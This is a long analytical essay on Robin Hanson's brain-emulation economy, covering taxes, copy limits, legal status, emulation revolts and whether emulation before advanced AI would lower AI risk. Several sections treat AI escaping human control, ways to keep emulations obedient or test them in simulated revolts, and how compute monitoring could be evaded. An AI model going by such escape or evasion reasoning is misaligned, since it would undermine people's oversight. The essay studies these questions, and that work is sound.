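Caplan found the prospects for humans comforting. In a 2016 Econlib post, he wrote that on Hanson's account emulations would "dominate" humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. This comparison is reassuring only for people who own shares. In another Econlib post, he complained that only about 2 per cent of *The Age of Em* covers the lives of biological humans.

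James Hughes, the bioethicist who debated Hanson, was frightened even though he owned mutual funds. He thought most people had little confidence that they would be better off once machines had devalued their work, because unaccountable elites controlled their political institutions and were content to see inequality grow. Hanson replied that his scenario was consistent with high or low concentration of capital, and attributed inequality among humans to some people's failure to insure. That judgement is harsh on households that, as Hanson himself later said, own little except their ability to earn. Hughes wanted a guaranteed basic income, which would work only if governments could tax the new wealth.

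Alexander expected humans with savings to become fantastically rich, like a doddering aristocracy, and to face pressure from people who wanted to take their property. According to his review, Hanson hopes that the rule of law would protect them, since rich emulations might fear being the next to lose their wealth. Retired emulations would also be allies, because they would have as much reason as human pensioners to defend old savings. By Alexander's arithmetic, an emulation that costs $100 a year to run at full speed could live indefinitely on $10 invested at 1 per cent if it ran at a thousandth of that speed, experiencing about a week every twenty years.

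Alexander doubted that the economy would need human owners forever. He argued that companies already sell mostly to other companies and institutions, and that trading algorithms are pushing out human investors, so firms might eventually gain by eliminating people altogether. Hanson offered no long-term assurances and agreed that it was reasonable to worry about what would be lost.

Diversification protects a saver when some assets fall and others rise, but it does little against a government or an army that seizes all of them. If the diversified household faced a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, its expected wealth would fall from $2.04 million to about $1.4 million. Moving money from shares into land would not reduce that risk, though holding some of it abroad might.

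## Could bans, taxes or bargains with emulations hold?

Whether a government could seize a saver's shares depends on laws that nobody has written yet. Hanson expected a fierce fight over them. In 1994 he observed that voters and politicians already lose their composure over genetic modification and foreign workers, and asked readers to imagine the reaction to "machine-people" with strange values who compete for everyone's wages. Governments might forbid emulation, restrict copying, tax emulations and compensate the people who lose, or give emulations the same legal standing as anyone else.

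| Policy | Who gains by breaking it | How others might detect a breach | If one country stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on emulation | A project with no legal competitors | Scanning plants, very large computer purchases, informers | Emulation arrives there, and its cheap services cross borders |
| Limit on copying | Employers who want cheap workers, and emulations who want copies | Inspection of computers, electricity use | Copying moves there |
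| Tax that compensates losers | Owners and emulations who hide from the tax | Audits of hardware and payrolls | Some emulations move, which limits the tax rate |
| Full legal integration | Pirates, and owners who would rather hold captives | Complaints from emulations, though a captive may reach nobody | Captive labour there undercuts free emulations elsewhere |

### Forbidding emulation

A ban could target the sciences that emulation depends on, such as neuroscience and imaging. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest post about Hanson's book, considers holding them back because its author fears that emulations might be unconscious and might take all the income of biological humans. But neuroscience also advances medicine, and imaging helps people monitor pollution and find landmines, so the post concludes that the benefits of this research probably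 outweigh the risks for now. Even a law against mapping mouse brains would anger hospitals long before it prevented anyone from emulating a person. A narrower law against scanning human brains for emulation would have fewer opponents, and a scanning plant with 16,000 microscopes would be hard to hide.

Hanson objected that some country would develop emulation anyway unless there was a world government or a strong agreement among many states. The ban would then only delay the transition, and perhaps make it more sudden. He added that even under a world government, people might use cryptography to copy emulations in secret.

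The reward for staying out of a ban also grows as more countries comply with it. Suppose again that an emulated lawyer costs $6,000 a year to run while human lawyers earn $150,000. If fifty countries permit emulation, competition soon removes most of the $144,000 difference. If only one does, it could keep much of the difference by limiting the number of emulated lawyers and charging slightly less than human lawyers do.

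Countries with a ban would have to stop buying the holdout's work as well, but a customs officer can't tell whether an emulation drafted a contract sent from abroad. Trade sanctions might work against a small country that needs foreign customers, but they would be much weaker against a large one, particularly if its economy started to double every few weeks. Shulman expected other nations to abandon their own rules in that case, to avoid falling under the leader's power.

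### Limiting copies

A government that accepted emulation could still license a fixed number of copies. In their debate, Hanson and Hughes agreed that labour rules strong enough to raise emulations' wages a lot would also greatly reduce the number of emulations, but disagreed about whether this was a drawback. Hanson said wages could stay far above the cost of hardware only if the state prevented the vast majority of possible emulations from existing. To stop selection for people who accept low pay, it would also have to limit how many copies each person made. He thought this would take population controls "far more Draconian" than China's at the time.

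Hughes was willing to impose limits on copying. He argued that only existing people have rights, so nobody is wronged when a copy is never made. Hanson leaned towards counting possible people too. He thought creating a copy is good if it would find its life worth living, and that preventing billions of such lives is a reason against the limits, though not necessarily a decisive one.

Hughes also proposed ordinary labour laws. Nobody could work more than 50 hours a week, employers could not use drugs or chips to make workers loyal, and emulations would spend at least 30 per cent of their processing time on themselves. He compared their effect to that of compulsory schooling, which turned children from cheap labour into an expense and so gave parents less reason to have them.

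The 50-hour week would hardly raise an employer's costs, because a second emulation could use the hardware while the first was switched off. The 30 per cent rule would raise the cost of a full year's work from $6,000 to about $8,600, since the emulation has to run during its free time. The rule would make an emulation's life better, but a human lawyer still couldn't compete.

The minimum would have to be much higher to protect human wages, which would tempt firms much more to cheat. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising emulations' wages to more than ten times the unregulated level. At ten times, the minimum in this example would be $60,000, and a firm that secretly ran 1,000 emulations at the unregulated wage would save $54 million a year. If inspectors had a one in ten chance of catching the firm each year, only a fine above $540 million would deter it.

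In *The Age of Em*, Hanson judges that strong global coordination could limit copying but would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Recent work on how states might verify agreements about AI allows a partial test of this, because emulations would need hardware similar to that used for AI.

### What inspectors could see

With today's hardware, an emulation would be hard to hide. It might need around 20,000 H100 processors, which at about 700 watts each would draw 14 megawatts, roughly what 11,000 American homes use. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells, and three firms make nearly all the fast memory. Regulators could therefore start by counting chips at a few factories instead of searching buildings around the world.

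Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules about thousands of high-end chips. These include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheats, so the proposal shows only that monitoring might become feasible in future.

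Any system that counts chips at the factory is vulnerable to smuggling. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist gave a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, despite American export controls. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, that many could run seven, too few to affect wages. But if hardware became a thousand times cheaper, smugglers who spent the same amount could support 7,000.

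A thousandfold fall is also roughly what emulations would need to compete with skilled workers, so monitoring would get harder just as the limit began to matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. After a thousandfold improvement, an emulation would need the equivalent of 20 H100s, just above that threshold. After another tenfold improvement, it would need two, and inspectors would have to look inside ordinary offices.

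Inspectors would also have to recognise an emulation when they found one. Its heavy use of memory might give it away, but an owner who knew what inspectors were looking for could run an AI program on the same machines as cover.

How much cheating a limit can survive depends on its purpose. A limit meant to protect wages could tolerate a few thousand illegal emulations, and a million would be noticed while each used as much electricity as 20 of today's H100s. Together they would draw 14 gigawatts, the output of about fourteen large nuclear reactors. If chips used a thousandth of the energy for the same work, a million emulations would draw only 14 megawatts and be easier to hide. But no plausible system of monitoring large facilities would stop a thief from running one stolen copy in a basement.

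Emulations could make good inspectors. Hanson suggests that short-lived police copies could study private information, report only the violations they found and then be erased, so that nothing else they learned would be disclosed. Citizens might accept such searches even if they would refuse them from human officers. Shulman thought that enforcing national rules on emulations might be difficult without emulated police. A government that limited everyone else's copies might therefore need to make many of its own, and neighbouring countries would have to trust it not to misuse them.

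Hanson's claim is convincing for the period he describes, when hardware is cheap. It is less convincing for the first years after a human emulation works, when a few governments that controlled the chip supply could probably enforce a limit if they agreed on one. They could use those years to settle other rules, but the limit would weaken as hardware improved.

### Taxing emulations and paying the losers

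Hanson argued in 1994 that if voters forced politicians to act, the politicians would do better to tax emulations and copies than to ban them, and should give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose. Wealth would grow more slowly than with no tax but faster than with no emulations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emulation adds $100 trillion to the value of other assets and cuts the value of human wages by $40 trillion. A ban would give up the net gain of $60 trillion. If a tax reduced the $100 trillion gain to $80 trillion but raised enough to cover the $40 trillion wage loss, nobody would be worse off and $40 trillion would be left over.

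A tax also gives people less reason to cheat than a ban does. Someone who secretly runs an emulated lawyer under a ban can earn up to $144,000 a year from her, because the ban keeps wages high. Under a tax of $3,000 a year per emulation, hiding her saves only $3,000. Many owners would pay that much for the courts' protection against thieves.

Emulations might not bear most of the tax. If people only make copies whose wages cover their costs, a $3,000 tax raises the lowest wage from $6,000 to $9,000. Customers pay more, and some copies are never made. A billion taxed emulations would bring in $3 trillion a year, which is $375 for each living human. At that rate, compensation would not replace a salary until there were many billions of emulations, but many people might lose their jobs well before then.

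A single country that refused to join could limit how high other countries set the tax without defeating the policy. An emulation can move abroad as a file, perhaps in minutes, but power stations, cooling systems and land can't. A government that taxed those would therefore lose less to tax havens than one that taxed emulations.

Hanson doubted that politicians would reach such a bargain, because they would have to identify the losers and political systems have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone. In a footnote he pointed out that the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy were counted separately. A displaced lawyer living on $30,000 a year has five times the income of an emulation on $6,000, but she may be unable to pay her rent, while the emulation's income covers everything it needs.

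Hanson pressed this point against Hughes by listing groups who might count as the poor: the copies with the least money each, families with few copies, humans whose income is low for what a human needs, or emulations whom a law prevents from existing. Hughes replied that he wanted to move money from rich to poor, whatever they were made of. Most voters would understand that principle, but a tax office would still have to choose a measure of poverty, and its choice would decide whether billions of people paid or received money.

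Workers would also have reason to doubt a promise of compensation. They can strike while employers need them, but once emulations have replaced them they can only vote or protest. Hughes asked whether Hanson was proposing to give mutual fund shares to everyone in rich and poor countries, and said he would welcome the idea. Shares handed out before wages fell would be safer than a promised annual payment, because a later government would have to confiscate the shares but could cut the payment in an ordinary budget.

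### Would emulations accept eviction?

Humans could agree on all of this and still face emulations that had no part in the agreement. In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", a 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Shulman asked what would happen when emulations could no longer pay for the hardware they ran on.

He imagined a Google server farm running millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all specialists in the same programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work more cheaply. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which means switching them off. Such evictions would be common, since investors would train one emulation and copy it instead of retraining every worker. Even a modest change in demand could make a whole population obsolete.

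Shulman asked whether the Alices would go peacefully or would use politics and violence to get the capital they needed to survive. Many other emulations would expect the same fate and might join them. He argued that the power to fight often depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal ownership. The owners of capital would therefore probably lose it unless they could make emulations reliably obedient. He quoted Yudkowsky, who thought it historically unrealistic that a larger, faster and smarter population would let biological humans treat it as something to be "milked and traded around" for more than a week.

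Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He pointed to poor societies that accepted early death, and argued that lenders would foresee the danger and guard against it. They could fit hardware with devices to track and disable it, as some car owners do against theft. They could avoid housing copies together if they would become obsolete at the same time, and train copies of one person for several different jobs so that the family could survive the loss of any one job. They could also test candidates in simulated revolts, or arrange for the owner who switches off a copy to be another copy of the same person.

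He also thought that owners might have to guarantee a retirement, perhaps immortality in a slow and cheap virtual world. But he expected societies that could do without such guarantees, and rarely suffered revolts, to have a substantial competitive advantage. His own estimates suggest the advantage would be small. An Alice whose hardware costs $5,000 a year at full speed could live indefinitely at a thousandth of that speed on $100 invested at 5 per cent. Retiring a million Alices would take $100 million, about 2 per cent of their annual hardware costs at full speed.

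The Alices might not find the offer attractive, though. Hanson acknowledges that instability in the wider civilisation limits how long slow retirees can expect to last. If the emulation era ended after two years, an Alice who had spent it running at a thousandth of human speed would have experienced about 18 hours. To accept, she would need some reason to believe that whoever came next would keep her running.

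### Promises made before birth

Hanson's contracts in *Shulman On Superorgs* would set in advance when a copy must end. A person deciding whether to make a copy may sincerely agree to this. The copy then wakes up remembering the promise, but she already has the life she got by making it, so keeping it can only leave her worse off.

The usual penalties for breaking a contract would not deter an emulation about to be deleted for lack of money, but other copies in its family have more to lose. Hanson proposed in 1994 that lenders could refuse to lend to an emulation if another copy in the family had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the family as a whole. He also mentioned holding every copy responsible for the crimes of any one of them, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost. If one copy of Alice refuses to leave, a million others face higher interest rates, which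 gives them a reason to make her go.

This threat is weakest in the case Shulman described. When all the Alices become obsolete together, none of them will need another loan, so lenders have nothing to withhold. Training copies for different jobs helps because it leaves some Alices with a future worth protecting. But this helps only if the Alices facing deletion care about those who will survive.

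Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether the bargain was fair. In the comments in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson said that possible people would prefer a chance at a short life to no life at all if they could take part in the deal. Shulman replied that they can't take part, and cited an earlier post in which Hanson had favoured deals between existing people, who have power, over sacrifices for powerless groups such as future generations. Although Hanson's argument gives humans a justification for offering the terms, it doesn't give the Alices a motive to respect them.

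### Short people, tall people and copies

Hanson also expected peace because most groups that could seize power never try. He compared a revolt by emulations to short people rising up tonight to kill all the tall people. Short people don't do this because they know blond people might be the next victims, and because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore advised letting emulations live, work, borrow and lend through the same institutions as humans. He warned against banishing them to space or the seas, treating them as property or imposing especially heavy taxes on them. The warning about taxes also limits how far his own tax proposal can go.

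Height is an unusually poor basis for a conspiracy. It varies continuously, so nobody knows exactly who counts as short, and short people have little else in common. The line between software and biology is much clearer. Emulations who seized only human property could reassure each other that no emulation's property would be next, although emulations with savings might not believe it.

Copies would also find it easier to conspire. A plot among 1,000 strangers would almost certainly leak, even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of informing the police. If 1,000 copies think so alike that either all of them inform or none does, the plot stays secret 99 per cent of the time. Real copies would fall between these cases, because their experiences differ. *Shulman On Superorgs* rightly notes that even people with identical values can coordinate badly, but identical values and shared memories still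 help.

The similarity between copies also helps the authorities. They could put one copy of Alice through a simulated uprising and learn roughly what the others would do. Hanson expects emulations to agree to enter simulations that they can't distinguish from reality at the time. A copy invited to revolt would have to wonder whether the invitation was a test, and he thinks such doubts would make emulations especially loyal in unusual situations. The tests protect against revolt only while someone trustworthy controls them.

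Friendship would be a weaker restraint than Hanson's comparison suggests. In *The Age of Em* he predicts that workers in large labour markets will be created in teams, socialise mostly within them, and end or retire together. He also expects cities to divide into districts by emulation speed. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would wait more than a subjective hour for the human to finish a five-second sentence, so few of its best friends would be human.

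Shared courts, banks and property registers could still keep the peace, because an emulation that owned shares would risk losing them if it attacked the system that recorded them. The Alices who own nothing and face eviction don't have this reason to avoid revolt. Integration would therefore prevent revolts best if it gave emulations some property as well as equal treatment in court.

### Property, persons and voters

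An investor who owned emulations outright could keep everything they earned above their costs. While emulated lawyers still earned close to $150,000, this profit would give people equally strong reasons to pay for scans and to steal them. Wages would later fall close to the cost of hardware, removing most of the profit, so the choice of legal status would matter most at the beginning, when the first projects would be lobbying over it.

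*The Future of Slavery* (Overcoming Bias) lists forces that discourage slavery today, including moral censure, strong states, better credit markets, complex jobs and the damage saboteurs can do. It expects many of these to continue in a world of emulations. It names only two trends that favor slavery, easier monitoring and easier prevention of escape. Both would be far stronger for emulations, since an owner could pause a worker, read its state and cut its only connection to the outside. Moral censure may also be weaker at first. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) doubted that emulations would be conscious, and a legislature that agreed with him would see little reason to free them.

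Giving emulations rights would change who pays for scanning. Suppose a scan costs $1 billion and 10,000 copies each earn $100,000 a year above their costs. An owner recovers the money in one year. If copies may leave and the law lets investors claim only a fifth of this surplus, recovery takes five years, and competition may have eliminated the surplus by then. Investors would fund fewer scans, so more of the money would have to come from charities, governments, or rich candidates who wanted to become emulations. But better candidates might volunteer, because they could expect to control their own lives afterwards.

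A law that recognized emulations as people would deter some buyers of stolen ones. Nobody could sell an emulation openly, and a captive who got a message out could testify against her captor. If emulations were property, a stolen one would look like any other, and a buyer could claim that he thought the sale was legal.

Giving every emulation a vote would reward copying. At a running cost of $6,000 a year per emulation, or about $16 a day, a party could create 10 million supporters for election day for about $164 million. Requiring a year's residence would raise the cost to $60 billion, but supporters with jobs would cover most of it themselves. Hanson says that one vote per emulation works badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible, though it needs intrusive monitoring. With speed weighting, a thousand copies running at a thousandth of human speed would together have one ordinary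 vote, so splitting into slow copies would gain no votes. But anyone who could afford to run a thousand times faster than a human would have a thousand votes.

Hughes suggested two chambers, one elected by personalities and one by bodies, much as the American Senate represents states and the House represents people. The personality chamber would limit the power of large families of copies, while the body chamber would let each copy defend its own interests. Without the body chamber, a million copies of Alice would share one vote when the legislature decided whether Google could evict them. Emulations could still gain seats in the body chamber by copying themselves, so the personality chamber would need a veto.

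## Would far-sighted actors try to get emulation before advanced AI?

Votes and property rights for emulations would matter much less if other AI already did most paid work when the first emulation was created. Some authors think the order of the two technologies also affects whether humanity survives. They worry that AI smarter than people could escape human control, and they have hoped that emulated people, who start with human values, might help make it safe. If that hope is sound, a far-sighted altruist has a reason to fund emulation now, decades before it could earn anything.

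### Emulated researchers as a safety team

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that emulation would probably improve the odds of a safe outcome. An AGI could copy itself across the world's computers and redesign itself, and she thought most changes on the scale it could cause would kill people. Emulations are a more familiar kind of mind, so a project could plan how to supervise them before running the first one.

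The speed of emulations would add to the advantage. Salamon noted that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If a project with the same lead ran its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures before a rival caught up. They might also take a longer view than humans, since they could live indefinitely. Computers would seem slower to them, so they would find it easier to keep track of an AI program they were testing.

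The 4,000 years depend on hardware that may be impossible to build. The 2026 LessWrong post on emulation and the AI transition assumes that a brain model must update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. To run N times faster than a human, all the processors have to finish each update and exchange their results within

100 / N microseconds

With the model spread over 20,000 of today's processors, the arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds per step, which rules out running at ten times human speed. The post puts the practical limit at about five times. At that speed, a four-year lead would give the researchers 20 subjective years, and a six-month lead would give them two and a half. Faster chips would help, but at 100 times human speed each step would have to finish within one microsecond, which is about as long as a signal takes to cross the network and return.

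Salamon didn't expect a world of emulations to last. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than human ones, so emulation would lead to AGI unless research somehow stopped. Engineers might also alter brains by trial and error, one family of copies might take over, or competition might strip minds of what they value, as Bostrom had warned. She listed four outcomes that could last: totalitarianism, extinction, and a controlled or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself in a runaway cycle. Emulation would lead to one of these, so its value depends on which it makes more likely.

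She was least certain that anyone could make emulation arrive before advanced AI. Advances in computing, brain imaging and neuroscience bring emulation nearer, but they also help people build brain-like AI.

### Bostrom's second transition

Bostrom examined the same plan in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a chapter summary for a reading group, lists three supposed advantages of emulations and his doubts about each. People understand how human minds perform, but they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. Emulations might inherit human values, but a copy could be accurate enough to do a job and still lack its original's conscience, and humans are often not very nice anyway. Emulation might also bring slower change than AI. That would give people time to react, but it would also make several competing powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom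 considered a danger.

Bostrom also thought that research towards emulation might produce a different kind of AI first. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that such efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous kind. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to give chosen goals, and it would lack the compassion that comes with a complete copy of a decent person. Eth draws safety as a J-shaped curve, which falls as a design becomes more brain-like and rises steeply only near a faithful copy. If the curve is roughly right, partway is the worst place for an emulation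 project to stop, but the curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on data.

Getting emulation first would also mean going through two dangerous transitions instead of one, because AI would still come later. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the risk from the arrival of emulation, and b the risk from AI that arrives in a world of emulations. Emulation first is safer if

e + (1 − e) · b < a

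Suppose the risk from AI is 30 per cent if it comes before emulation (a), and the risk from the transition to emulation is 5 per cent (e). Getting emulation first then lowers the total risk only if the later risk from AI (b) is below about 26 per cent. The emulated researchers would have to make AI about an eighth less dangerous just to compensate for the extra transition.

Bostrom gives some reasons to think emulations could make the arrival of AI safer. AI would have less of an advantage over minds that were already fast and numerous, and the leader in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI undisturbed. Eth adds that fast emulations could give an AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from. He concludes that emulation first would be better, but admits that the competition in Hanson's scenario might select emulations for profit rather than ethics and lead firms to skimp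 on safety. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the combined effect of both transitions is unclear.

The risk of producing brain-inspired AI as a by-product weakens the case for pursuing emulation. Suppose reaching emulation first would reduce the total risk from 30 to 20 per cent, but brain-inspired AI would raise it to 50 per cent. A programme that always ended in one or the other would lower the risk only if it reached emulation more than two-thirds of the time.

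People's answers also depend on whose lives they count. Someone who cares only about people already alive has a reason to want advanced technology soon, because many of those people will otherwise die of old age. A selfish 70-year-old might therefore accept a much riskier transition than an altruist would.

### Why firms would sell the halfway results

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post, builds on Bostrom's worry to argue that funders should stay away. Its author believes that a true human emulation would be very helpful and worth considerable risk. But a project must first produce partial emulations, meaning anything that captures part of what makes brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of one neuron. AI developers are better equipped to exploit such results than the people who discover them. By this reasoning, solving between 5 and 95 per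 cent of the problem does harm, and most projects that make progress will end up in that range.

A firm working on emulation has strong incentives to sell partial results to AI developers. Suppose it discovers how cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learn from experience. It can sell the discovery to an AI developer for $500 million today, or keep it secret until it has a human emulation in fifteen years. If its investors require a return of 20 per cent a year, secrecy would have to add $7.7 billion to the eventual profit. It might add nothing, because somebody else could make the same discovery next year. Selling would also help to pay for the rest of the work. An altruist therefore has most reason to fear the partial products that make emulation easier to finance.

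A firm that made a faithful emulation would want to modify it to work faster, concentrate on its task and connect directly to other software. After enough changes, the emulation would become brain-inspired AI derived from a human mind. Laws that protected emulations would strengthen the incentive to make these changes, because the firm would not owe wages or retirement to a system that courts did not regard as a person.

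Investors are already funding brain research without requiring it to produce an emulation of anyone. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build brain-inspired AI that uses less electricity than language models. The round valued Flourish at $2.5 billion and was about 140 times the size of Eon's. According to the post on harmful research, one of Flourish's neuroscientists wants to collect data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

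The post considers several ways for a project to avoid helping such firms and finds none convincing. A secret project would have to stay secret through many years of difficult research with a large staff. A project could promise to copy brains without understanding them, but it would still need small models for testing, and a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of one. It could fill gaps in its knowledge with machine learning, but the result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then drift into something inhuman. Leaving out learning altogether would be safer, but according to the post, an emulation that is accurate for only a minute would probably be about as useful as the language models that already exist.

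As a hypothetical example, a project might have a 5 per cent chance of producing an emulation in time to cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a 30 per cent chance of producing only a partial model that raises the risk by 2 points. The expected reduction in risk is 0.5 points and the expected increase is 0.6, so an altruist should not fund the project, even though success would lower the risk by five times as much as a partial model would raise it.

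The size of the harm is disputed. The LessWrong post on the AI transition estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far. The post on harmful research agrees that the contribution has been small, but attributes this to brain emulation not having progressed very far. A day may be a fair estimate for a typical project, but it is a less reliable guide to a project that succeeds far beyond any in the past, which is what a funder who hopes to get emulation first is hoping for.

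Some kinds of brain research may be safer than others. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with its main point about emulation projects but defends mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks human drives, including whatever makes people kind, depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons outside the cortex. Laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all would take centuries. A whole-brain map would show researchers which groups to study first. He argues that it would reveal much less about how the cortex learns, because the cortex is fairly uniform and they can already study it in small samples.

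The post's author replied that funders have often paid for "safety" research that mostly advanced AI, and that they can't reliably identify the exceptions. Eth had proposed a different exception, nanoscale probes that could observe synapses in a living brain. He thought emulation was unlikely without them, so funding probes would favour faithful copies. But he also expected probes to benefit neuroscience in general, including the research that brain-inspired AI needs. Byrnes's exception is easier to defend because it relies on a difference between parts of the brain, whereas probes can be used on any part.

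### Could emulation still arrive in time?

By late 2026, language models were drafting reports and writing software for paying customers, while no laboratory had a convincing emulation of a fly. The LessWrong post's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Asimov Press's optimistic date for a human brain emulation is the late 2040s, and that emulation would be of a generic brain, without any particular person's memories.

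Advocates of a crash programme hope to close this gap. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discuss one such plan, which the organiser of their dialogue called "huge if true". The LessWrong post argues that money probably could not speed up the work that much. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, and training more and building laboratories for them would take years. According to the post, extra funding would probably have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

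AI is speeding up part of the work. PATHFINDER, Google's tracing tool, was trained on thousands of human-checked neurons. It scores how much two fragments would look like a real neuron if joined, and rejects implausible joins. But if correcting tracing errors took up half of a project's time, making that correction eighty times faster would shorten the project by just under half, and even a perfect tool would save only slightly more.

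The other half is mostly laboratory work. Max Schons reports in Asimov Press that a team from Harvard, Janelia and Google needed hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scan the same brain. Januszewski and Jain have announced a preliminary release of a dataset of this kind. Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by chemistry.

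Schons has also changed his mind about the purpose of emulation. He began his research mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, because he thought that AI whose thought and behaviour came directly from human brains might share human values. AI's rapid development has made him less certain, and he now stresses medical research and the study of consciousness instead. He also hopes that emulations will reveal nature's computational solutions so that engineers can use them elsewhere, which is much the same by-product that worries Bostrom.

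Salamon mentioned another route, in which a partly controlled AGI helps create emulations, which then design more advanced AI. The LessWrong post estimates how long creating the emulations would take. Even with superhuman help, neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, so working out the rules of learning would take three to twelve months. Testing the method on a mouse would take another two to four months, and scanning a human two to four more. The post estimates that the whole sequence might take six months if almost everything worked the first time, but could easily take more than a year.

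AI developers would have to hold back for that year, but the emulations would give them little commercial reason to. By the post's figures, even an emulation running at five times human speed would cost 40 times as much as a $200-an-hour professional for the same work, and its processors could instead run at least 1,250 copies of a leading AI model. Engineers might train a smaller network to imitate the emulation more cheaply. The post's author thinks such a network could imitate the next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how a person's beliefs develop over months.

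Emulations would therefore have to be valuable because they were particular, trusted people. The post also gives reasons to doubt this. Small chemical changes alter how people think and feel, so a slightly inaccurate emulation might behave like someone drunk or insane. Researchers can also inspect an AI model in more detail than a brain, and can learn about human values by asking living humans. These objections are strong against using emulations as cheap labour but weaker against Salamon's proposal, which needs only a few emulations, provided that nobody builds more advanced AI while they work.

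### What 0.3 basis points means

The LessWrong post therefore estimates how much $100 million spent now would help emulations arrive in a world that has halted further AI development, before the halt collapsed. The author assumes that most work done before AGI would soon be obsolete, so the money would shorten a twelve-month project by only about 0.3 months.

That saving matters only if the halt ends during those 0.3 months. If the chance of collapse is h a month, the project takes T months and the money saves Δ months, the probability is about

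h · Δ · e^(−h·T)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A very stable halt would outlast the project anyway, and a very fragile one would collapse long before the end. The money helps most when h is 1/T, which gives about 0.9 per cent. Since the timing is unlikely to be so convenient, the author uses 0.3 per cent.

The rest is a chain of guesses. The author puts a 10 per cent chance on emulations being useful for safety at all and, if they are, a 10 per cent chance on the world being able to sustain a halt. In that case, getting emulations in time is assumed to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable, by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of three in a million for $100 million, which is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

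Reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by three in a million would save 24,000 lives in expectation, at about $4,200 each. The investment looks poor mainly in comparison with other ways of reducing the same risk. The first dollars also achieve more than later ones. The author estimates a risk reduction of 1.5 basis points per billion dollars for a $10 million grant, but only 0.05 for a $1 billion grant.

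Doubling one of the 10 per cent guesses would double the answer, and if a halt were already in force, the answer would be ten times higher, at 3 basis points per billion. The calculation leaves out the harm from helping AI developers, which could make the total negative. It is better evidence for small grants and patience than for any particular number.

### Hanson's wager on emulation

Hanson disagrees that advanced AI would leave emulations with nothing to do. In *The Age of Em*, he expected his analysis to be useful for at least 5 per cent of future situations, without assuming that emulations came first. In a later blog post, he gave his scenario an 80 per cent chance of being a useful guide and offered to bet on it at even odds.

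Hanson argues that an old technology lasts when its uses are so varied that the new one isn't better at all of them. Asphalt carries most traffic and air conditioning dominates in rich, hot places, but people still walk, build with wood and read paper books. Mental work is also extremely varied. Computers now have an advantage because their hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same. Emulation would let the brain's software run on that hardware too, and Hanson expects emulations to win back many jobs that humans had lost to machines.

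He also thinks that the brain's software is far better integrated than anything programmers write, and that artificial software would need enormous investment to match it at the tasks brains do best. He thinks his scenario would still be relevant even if emulations earned only 10 per cent of world income. As in the 2008 debate, he considers it very unlikely that one team will suddenly build AI that does nearly everything better.

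The bet he proposed starts when emulations become as cheap as the median human worker. He would win if, within a certain number of doublings of the economy, emulated work earned more than a certain share of world income for some period. He left both numbers open. Because the bet starts only once emulations are that cheap, his forecast doesn't require emulation to arrive before advanced AI, and if they never became that cheap, neither side would win.

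The premise about hardware looks doubtful. An emulation and an AI model could use the same processors, but the LessWrong estimates are about 20,000 processors for the emulation and 8 to 16 for the model. Language models also do many kinds of mental work with one general design, which fits poorly with the expectation that general ability would come from slowly collecting specialised tools. But several companies build these models, so Hanson may still be right that no single team will pull far ahead.

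### What each view recommends

| View | Funder | State | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon: emulation first probably helps | Look for research that speeds up faithful copies more than brain-inspired AI | Build a lead in emulation and spend it on safety work | Support such research, or join it |
| *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* | Stay out, with wiring maps as a possible exception | Treat models of how brain cells learn as sensitive AI research | Work on something else |
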